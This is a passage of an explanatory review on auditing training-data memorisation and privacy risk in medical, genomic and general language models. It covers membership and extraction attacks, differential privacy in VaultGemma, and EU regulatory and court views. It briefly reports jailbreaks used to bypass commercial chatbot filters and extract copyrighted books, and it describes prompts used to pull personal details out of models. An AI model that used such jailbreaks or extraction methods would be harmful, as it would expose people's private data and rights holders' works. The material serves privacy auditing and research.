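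As a less demanding substitute, Tonekaboni and colleagues change a personal detail and check whether the prediction changes. In two flagged cases, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, small changes in age made little difference, which suggests the model was using a general pattern. They would treat a large shift after a small change as memorisation, but that result would be harder to interpret because age is itself a medical risk factor, and the predicted likelihood of alcohol abuse did fall for older patients. A better perturbation would change something that identifies the patient but has no medical meaning, such as the order of two routine blood tests taken on the same morning.

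The two tests of internal information found little. A classifier trained on embeddings, the model's internal lists of numbers that summarise a patient's history, predicted sensitive diagnoses about as well as chance. A membership attack on 10,000 patients found no significant difference between the training and test groups.

The last test covers vulnerable subgroups. Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted the model with a patient's age and a diagnosis or procedure code that occurs only once in the training data. Two codes, for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, led to high predicted likelihoods of a sensitive diagnosis. Both codes already reveal a sensitive condition, so the model may only have restated the prompt. They also ran the earlier tests separately on patients over 85, who make up about 5% of the dataset. Old age or a rare disease makes a leaked record easier to trace to a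 person, so the same amount of memorisation does more harm in these groups. Auditors will also find the fewest matching controls for these groups.

### Language models trained on hospital notes

Clinical notes contain names and dates in plain text, so memorisation can be easier to see. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 to suggest diagnoses from 10,000 inpatient records at Yale New Haven Health. They then gave the model the beginning of each record and checked whether its output shared 30 consecutive tokens with the rest of the record.

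| Prompt length | Records with a match before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

The model before fine-tuning is a useful negative control. It had presumably never seen these private records, so its 7.24% probably comes from standard phrases and text repeated from the prompt. But it underestimates the false positives, because fine-tuning also teaches the model the hospital's usual wording, which it could then reproduce for any patient. Li and colleagues had set aside 2,000 records for testing diagnostic accuracy. Running the same extraction test on those records would have shown how many of the matches come from that wording.

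The study's most alarming figure also lacks a comparison with held-out patients. The 10,000 outputs contained 3,192 pieces of protected health information that also appeared in the patient's real notes: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some are surely memorised, but a prompt may already give the age, and the name of a doctor who signs hundreds of radiology reports is predictable. The study's invented example of a leaked name is the name of a doctor signing a report. Without a count for held-out patients, nobody can tell how many of the 3,192 reveal anything the model learned from that patient's record.

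Li and colleagues also studied models that other groups had trained further on medical text. One of them, Meditron-7B, reproduced 30 tokens from 10.48% of clinical guidelines, compared with 1.23% for Llama 2, the model it started from. Much of this was boilerplate. Of 400 longer matches they read by hand, 192 were copies of one website's disclaimer. Meditron still reproduced much of its memorised text after fine-tuning on new tasks. Matches it produced both before and after fine-tuning made up 62% to 87% of all its guideline matches, depending on prompt length.

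Stopping training early only partly limited memorisation. In a medical version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on the Yale records, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth epoch, while loss on validation patients kept falling until the seventh. A developer who follows the standard practice of stopping at the lowest validation loss will therefore still get a model that has memorised some of the records.

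### Random canaries in DNA

DNA has only four letters, and related organisms share long stretches of it. One way to rule out shared ancestry as the explanation for a match is to plant random sequences in the training data. In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 100 random 64-letter canaries. There are about 3 × 10^38 possible sequences of that length, so a match with a natural genome is practically impossible, and a random sequence is very unlikely to be repetitive. They planted each canary between one and 20 times among 1,000 ordinary sequences, trained four models on the result, and used beam search to try to recover each canary from its beginning.

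A small transformer recovered 8% to 12% of the canaries planted once and 88% to 100% of those planted 20 times. Nemecek and colleagues also fine-tuned Evo, a model with 7 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Evo still recovered every canary, including those planted once, when the ordinary sequences came from bacteria, yeast or a collection of gene promoters. When the ordinary sequences were random too, its recovery rate was 5%, 96% or 100%, depending on the random seed, so an auditor who trained only one model could have reported any of these rates.

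The conditions strongly favour memorisation. The 900 copies of the 100 canaries made up almost half of the training sequences, and training lasted up to 25 epochs for Evo and 50 for the others. The rates therefore don't indicate what a model would retain from a large collection of genomes.

Nemecek and colleagues also report no results for canaries they generated but never planted. This omission matters most for DNABERT-2, a model that learns by filling in hidden letters. Its recovery rate stayed at about 12% to 15% whether a canary appeared once or 20 times. Memorisation should increase with repetition, so some or all of those recoveries could be false positives.

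Another of the study's checks fails its positive control. Nemecek and colleagues tested whether simple features distinguish canaries from ordinary sequences, to find out whether someone could filter out the canaries before training. Length should separate them perfectly, because canaries have 64 letters and ordinary sequences 256, yet the reported AUC for length is 0.506. The analysis may have mixed up the two groups. Perplexity, a measure of average loss, hints at the same problem, because it differs by no more than about 2% between canaries and ordinary training sequences for every model and dataset. If the groups were mixed up, the reported membership AUCs of 0.70 to 0.79 may partly reflect the difference between short random strings and real DNA. The small transformer's steep rise with repetition is harder to explain this way, so it remains the study's best evidence of memorisation.

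### Extracting natural sequences from Evo 2

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, tried to recover natural sequences from the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, Evo's successor, without changing the model. They worked with bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria carry. Their attack needs only the generated text:

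1. Take a prefix of 300 or 500 letters from a known sequence, rejecting repetitive ones.
2. Generate 30 continuations of 5,000 letters each.
3. Keep any group of at least eight continuations in which every pair is at least 99% identical over at least 70% of its length. Agreement between random samples suggests that the model has a strong preference for one continuation.

They then compared the groups with a separate part of the training data, and removed matches that had other explanations.

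| Requirement, added to those above | Groups remaining |
|---|---|
| At least eight similar continuations | 888 |
| Matches at least 500 letters of a training sequence, with 99% identity | 85 |
| Matches only one record and passes the repetition filters | 22 |
| No source sequence at least 99% identical | 11 |
| No source sequence at least 98% identical | 4 |

The repetition filters reject a continuation if simple patterns or repeats make up 30% or more of it, or if one letter occurs 20 times in a row. They are necessary because ranking DNA by perplexity mostly finds repeats. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues took the lowest-perplexity continuation from each of 27 runs, as an attack on a text model might. None of the 27 matched a training sequence, and 26 failed a repetition or complexity filter.

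The last two rows deal with shared ancestry. If the source sequences, from which the attacker draws prefixes, already contain a near-copy of the recovered DNA, the attacker has learned little, and the match may come from what related organisms have in common. Lowering the limit to 98% also excludes slightly more distant relatives. Three of the four remaining groups contain overlapping parts of one phage genome, about 3,500 letters long, and the fourth contains 517 letters of a plasmid. Under the strictest filter, the 304 runs, each designed to generate 9,000 continuations, therefore recovered two regions.

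Even those two could have come from related sequences, because the screen searched only the attacker's half of the phage and plasmid data, whereas Evo 2 trained on more than 8.8 trillion letters from all kinds of life. The experiment with damaged copies showed that a language model can piece together a passage from similar ones. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that an inexact copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one. If genomic models behave similarly, Evo 2 could have assembled the phage sequence from several related phages. The recovery would still count as memorisation of that family of phages, but not of the individual genome.

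Mao and colleagues did not run the attack on genomes from outside the training data, which would be the closest equivalent of Cooper and colleagues' control passages. An auditor could run it on phages sequenced after the training data's cutoff date, and compare how often the model reproduces 500 letters of those phages with how often it does so for phages it was trained on. New phages also have relatives in the training data, so the auditor would have to match the two groups on how close their nearest relatives in that data are.

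The matching rule would have to change for human genomes, because two people's DNA differs at only roughly one letter in a thousand. A 500-letter output that matches one person with 99% identity will usually match almost everyone. The private information is in the few positions that vary, and Nemecek and colleagues note that a few hundred of those are enough to identify most people. An audit of a model trained on patients' genomes would therefore have to score only the variable positions and compare the results with those for held-out people of similar ancestry, including relatives of people in the training data.

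## What an audit result says about real privacy risk

An audit of a hospital's model might find that a membership attack correctly identifies 4% of the patients in the training data, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Patients want to know whether an employer could use the model to learn about their illness, and these rates alone can't settle that. It depends on how exposed their own records are, what the employer already knows and what access it has to the model. The answer can also change when the hospital updates the model.

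### What a failed attack leaves open

A weak attack can make a leaky model look private. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-tested five privacy defences for image classifiers. One of them, HAMP, randomises the model's confidence scores but keeps the ranking of its answers. This weakens any attack that relies on confidence, without removing anything from the model's weights.

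Aerni and colleagues adapted an attack to each defence and tested it on the records most at risk. They found about ten times as much leakage as a standard evaluation did. Because they changed both the attack and the tested records, we can't tell from the tenfold figure how much the stronger attack contributed. None of the five defences protected privacy as well as DP-SGD at similar accuracy, even though the researchers had set DP-SGD's noise so low that its proved guarantee was meaningless.

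An audit of a language model can go wrong in the same way if an output filter or a chat template blocks the attack. Cooper and colleagues therefore make no claim about a passage that scores below their threshold.

An auditor can put a limit on how many patients one particular attack would expose. If the attack extracts nothing from the records of 3,000 randomly chosen patients, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the attack would work on fewer than about one patient in 1,000. In a hospital with 200,000 patients, that could still be about 200 people, and another attack might expose others.

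### Averages and the people most at risk

Aerni and colleagues illustrate the problem with averages by imagining a "defence" that reveals whether one chosen person is in the training data and nothing about anyone else. If an auditor tests it on 100,000 people, the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by only about 0.001 percentage points, and testing more people would shrink this gap further. The audit would make privacy look almost perfect, although the chosen person has none.

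Exposure can be almost as uneven in real data. Aerni and colleagues measured how exposed each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photos was, using 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the photos. They set a separate threshold for each photo so that only 0.1% of the models not trained on it were wrongly flagged as having trained on it.

| Photos tested | True-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
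|---|---|
| All photos together | 4% |
| The 500 most exposed | 63% |
| The single most exposed | 99.9% |

The most exposed photos were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land. As described in the previous section, Knolle and colleagues later found that some medical models also exposed a few patients to near-perfect attacks while leaking little on average.

Training 20,000 models is impractical for a routine audit. Aerni and colleagues got close to the result for the most exposed photo with only 64 models, by planting 500 mislabelled photos as canaries. But mislabelled canaries don't work for a defence that ignores labels, and Aerni and colleagues describe finding strong canaries for any given defence as an open problem. It is also unclear for language models which artificial records would be as exposed as the most exposed real ones.

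The average is still useful for estimating how many people a leak would affect. In this experiment, 4% of each 25,000-photo training set is 1,000 photos. But the average doesn't measure any one patient's exposure, and a hospital can lower it by adding thousands of routine records without protecting anyone who was already exposed.

### What an attacker would learn

A membership attack requires a copy of the record, or something close to it, so the harm depends on what membership adds to what the attacker already knows. Suppose an HIV clinic trains a model on its patients' routine blood tests, and an employer has an employee's results from a workplace medical. The results don't mention HIV, but if the employer can establish that the clinic's training data included them, the employer learns the diagnosis. If the model were trained on everyone who visited a general hospital, the same attack would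 reveal only that the employee had been there.

The CNIL gives a similar example of a model that predicts lung cancer from patients' addresses, medical histories and habits. The few patients from certain areas have unusual records, and an attacker might use the model's predictions to work out whether they have cancer. The CNIL considers these rare records enough reason to require attack tests. In another example, a model that recognises household appliances from electricity use could reveal which homes took part in the data collection, because it is more confident about rare appliances in those homes.

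For a public web page, such as a Wikipedia article, membership usually reveals little about the people it mentions, since anyone who can test the page can already read it. Extraction is a greater concern, particularly if the page has since been taken down or the model repeats a phone number to someone who never saw it. Records that are easy to detect are often hard to extract, so an auditor has to choose the test that matches the harm. A low extraction rate, for example, wouldn't reassure the clinic's patients.

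Audits mostly measure what a determined attacker could obtain. According to Lemley and Cooper, researchers have rarely studied how often ordinary users receive training data by accident, and understand it poorly. An extraction rate therefore can't be read as the chance that a chatbot will reveal someone's details in normal use.

### Access to the model or to a product

A chat product can pass a test that its underlying model would fail, because the product's users may see only filtered text and can make only a limited number of queries.

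Content filters don't reliably prevent extraction, though. Lemley and Cooper describe experiments in which Ahmed and colleagues got past the filters of four commercial products and extracted copyrighted books. They needed jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's restrictions, for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3.

The CNIL allows a developer to argue that a product falls outside the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, even if the model inside it does not. The developer must make it impossible for users to access or recover the model by any means reasonably likely to be used, and its assessment must always include attacks on the finished product. To show that the model itself is anonymous, the developer must also consider direct access to the weights, including by unauthorised people. Contracts and access limits can reduce the risk, but the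 CNIL doesn't accept them as substitutes for anonymisation.

An audit of a chat product is evidence about that product with its current filters. If the developer later publishes the weights, or someone steals them, the audit no longer describes what an attacker can do.

### When a result expires

Further training can add new memorised text and make old text easier to extract. Lemley and Cooper cite work in which fine-tuning GPT-4 allowed researchers to extract additional pre-training data, although the reasons aren't well understood. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, so an attacker may be able to do this without having the weights. If a hospital audits its model in January and fine-tunes it on new letters in March, it needs to test the new letters and repeat the tests on the old ones.

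An unchanged model can fail a later audit because extraction methods improve. The CNIL recommends that developers regularly check whether their analysis is still valid. If someone extracts personal data from a model the developer had considered anonymous, the developer must assess whether this is a data breach. It must notify the CNIL within 72 hours if the breach is likely to put people at risk. The developer isn't necessarily at fault if it had tested the model properly and an unforeseeable advance made the extraction possible. In serious cases, however, the CNIL may require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model.

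### VaultGemma's guarantee

Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks not yet invented. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained entirely with DP-SGD. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

At ε = 2, ignoring δ, a membership attack with a false-positive rate of 1% can have a true-positive rate of at most e² times that, or about 7.4%. This limit holds even for the most unusual sequence and even if the attacker has the model's weights.

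Fine-tuning VaultGemma also can't weaken the guarantee for its pre-training sequences because, as Cebere and colleagues note, later computation can't weaken differential privacy. The guarantee doesn't cover the new data used for fine-tuning. A hospital that privately fine-tunes an ordinary public model protects its own letters but not the data from the model's original training. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

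VaultGemma's published ε and δ alone don't rule out the complete leak of a sequence somewhere in its dataset. The dataset contains 13 trillion tokens, enough for about 13 billion sequences. A process that published each sequence in full with a probability of 1.1 × 10^−10 would satisfy the guarantee, yet it would publish 1.4 sequences on average. This calculation doesn't show that VaultGemma has exposed a sequence, because the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way.

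Privacy at this level greatly reduced performance. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions in a trivia test correctly, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3, a non-private Google model of the same size. Part of the gap may come directly from the guarantee, because trivia questions often concern facts that appear in few documents. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues describe VaultGemma's overall performance as comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

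### Why repeated facts fall outside the guarantee

VaultGemma's unit of privacy is a sequence, and a person may appear in many sequences. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit.

Suppose a hospital's access code appears in several training sequences. Without any of them, the model would guess the four digits correctly once in 10,000 attempts. Adding the first sequence can multiply that probability by at most e², or about 7.4. Adding the second can multiply the result by 7.4 again, and so on, so the limit for k sequences is e^(2k) times the original probability. Ignoring δ, the guarantee allows the following:

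| Sequences containing the code | Largest possible increase | Highest possible chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 0.07% |
| 2 | 55 times | 0.5% |
| 3 | 403 times | 4% |
| 4 | 2,981 times | 30% |
| 5 | 22,026 times | No limit |

These are worst-case limits, and the real chance may be much lower. But once the code appears in five sequences, the guarantee no longer rules out a model that always reveals it. In a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many.

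This is how a language model should treat public knowledge, because it should remember facts like the capital of France. But private facts can repeat too. For example, a patient with twelve hospital letters may have the same diagnosis in all of them. Sinha and McKenna say that user-level differential privacy, which treats all of one person's data as a single unit, would be better where developers can match data to people. Hospitals can usually do this with patient numbers. Web text often can't be matched to people, and a person's details may also appear in pages that others wrote.

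### Testing VaultGemma for memorisation

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues at Google also ran an extraction test on VaultGemma, using about a million training samples spread uniformly across the different text collections. They gave the model 50 tokens of each sample and compared its output with the next 50. They found no exact matches and no outputs within an edit distance of 10%. Every earlier Gemma model had some detectable memorisation.

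If the million samples were a simple random sample, finding no matches would put the extraction rate below about three in a million with 95% confidence. That would still allow as many as about 38,000 extractable sequences among 13 billion. A uniform sample is also a poor way to find gaps in this guarantee, because it will contain few heavily repeated sequences.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, looked for those gaps by testing VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for a Llama model of the same size and 10.9% for a Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

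This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which is very weak for a passage with five copies. The 7.6% is also not a reliable measure of memorisation, because Google hasn't confirmed that the passages were in VaultGemma's training data, and Diwan and colleagues report no comparison with unseen text. Some matches must be memorised, though. In one, VaultGemma produced the second half of a hash, which it could hardly have predicted from general patterns. VaultGemma's rate may be lower partly because it is a weaker model and predicts ordinary text less well.

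Diwan and colleagues also sent the model 200 prompts such as "Email address of Sarah is" and found details of a real person in two of the outputs. One output gave a council employee's name and employer. They don't treat this as evidence of memorisation, because they used common names in the prompts and couldn't search the training data. If the model did memorise the employee's details, those details had probably appeared on several pages, in which case a guarantee that covers each sequence separately would have given the employee little protection.

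### What European data protection authorities ask for

The EDPB's test for anonymity covers both personal data extracted directly from the model and personal data that users obtain through queries, intentionally or not. The likelihood of each must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough. National authorities judge this case by case, considering how unusual the training records are, what other information an attacker could find, and how much time and money an attack would take.

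If a developer can show that using a model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to that use. In the EDPB's view, this can be true even if the developer trained the model on unlawfully processed data, provided the finished model is anonymous.

One successful extraction by reasonable means is enough to show that a model fails this standard. Attack tests can't show that a model meets it, because that would require evidence about every person in the data and every method an attacker is reasonably likely to use, taking technological developments into account. The EDPB also sets no numerical value for "insignificant", so an auditor who measures an extraction risk of one in 100,000 can't say whether the model passes.

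Differential privacy comes closer to establishing anonymity, since it limits all attacks on all records. But VaultGemma's guarantee protects individual sequences rather than people, who are the EDPB's concern, so it alone wouldn't establish anonymity for someone who appears in several sequences. A developer would need a guarantee for each person, or evidence that nobody's details appear in more than one sequence.

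The EDPB's standard also goes beyond memorisation to cover personal data that the model inferred, which may be inaccurate. If a model generates a false statement that a named patient has HIV, an extraction test finds no match with the training data and records no leak. A correct inference from general medical patterns raises a similar problem. In Stibbe and colleagues' audit, the model predicted depression about as often for held-out patients as for training patients, so the test detected no memorisation. A regulator might still ask whether the predictions relate to identifiable people.

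The CNIL gives more practical instructions. It lists signs that a model needs attack tests, including rare or duplicated records, many parameters for the amount of training data, and training without differential privacy. A model with none of these signs may still be unsafe. The tests may include attempts to extract or reconstruct training data, membership inference attacks, and a measurement of how much the model could store.

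The CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks. In its example, a hospital pre-trains a language model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports. Simple queries extract some of the public text but none of the reports. The hospital can stop there if it treats the reports as being as easy to extract as the public text and protects them accordingly. Otherwise, it can run more difficult attacks to find out how exposed the reports are. This approach makes sensible use of incomplete evidence because the hospital assumes the worst about anything it hasn't tested thoroughly.

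CNIL says its planned software library, PANAME, is meant to assess whether a model processes personal data. A library can make attacks easier to run and compare, and a successful attack could show that the model does. If all the attacks fail, the regulator still has to judge whether they covered the methods someone would realistically use.

### What courts ask for

Copyright disputes are often about whether the model contains a copy of a work. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, which represents songwriters and music publishers in Germany, in a case against OpenAI. According to Lemley and Cooper, the court held that memorised song lyrics, which had appeared in ChatGPT's outputs, were copies in the model under EU copyright law. The decision is under appeal. In the same month, an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing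 copy of Getty Images' photographs. The courts judged different kinds of model on different evidence, so the rulings don't necessarily conflict on the facts.

US courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy. In US cases about training, defendants generally concede that they copied the works and argue that the copying was fair use. Proving that a work was in the training data would therefore add little, even if membership attacks were reliable enough to prove it.

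US law requires a copy to be stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work from it. Lemley and Cooper therefore expect the ease of extraction to decide whether a model counts as a copy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases. If a short prompt makes a model produce almost all of a Harry Potter novel every time, they think a court would probably treat the model much like a computer that stores the book.

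Lemley and Cooper are less sure about a passage that appears once in 1,000 attempts. Nobody would say that the model stores the other 999 outputs, so it seems odd to say that it stores this one. They compare the model to a word processor, which can produce any novel but doesn't contain them all. But each of the other outputs might have a probability of only one in 100 million, which would make the memorised passage 100,000 times as likely as any of them. They tentatively conclude that when extraction takes thousands of attempts, there is probably no copy in the legal sense, even though the model has memorised the text.

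This test depends heavily on the decoding method. A passage with a probability of 0.1% may still be the most probable output, so beam search could return it every time. The same passage could look like a stored copy with beam search and a rare accident with random sampling. An auditor can report both results, but which one matters is a legal question.

The choice would make a large difference for *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B. In the experiments described earlier, 68.5% of the book scored above the threshold for memorisation, but only 12.3% was extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Under Lemley and Cooper's approach, a court would give little weight to the first figure and might consider even the second too generous. It would also have to exclude text that copyright doesn't protect, such as the standard copyright notice at the front of a book, which models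 often memorise and an extraction rate may count as part of the work.

Filters could matter more to a court than to a data protection authority. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court might treat a copy that users can't practically reach as too trivial to infringe, though they acknowledge that this would extend existing law. A tested and well-filtered product would then help the defendant, but the EDPB would still want to know what someone could extract with direct access to the model.

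Technical reports on memorisation are already written with this dispute in mind. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues say in a footnote to their results that a model memorises attributes of its training data that sometimes allow it to generate the text, and they deny implying that it "contains" the data in the sense of holding a copy. The Munich court treated memorised lyrics as copies, so an auditor's choice of words doesn't settle the legal question.

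A failed extraction can also influence a case. Lemley and Cooper couldn't get Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although the book was in its training data. They conclude that the model apparently contains no copy of the book in the legal sense, but they expect later methods to extract more text. If a court relied on such a result, its decision about whether the model contains a copy would depend partly on how effective the available attacks were at the time of the trial.
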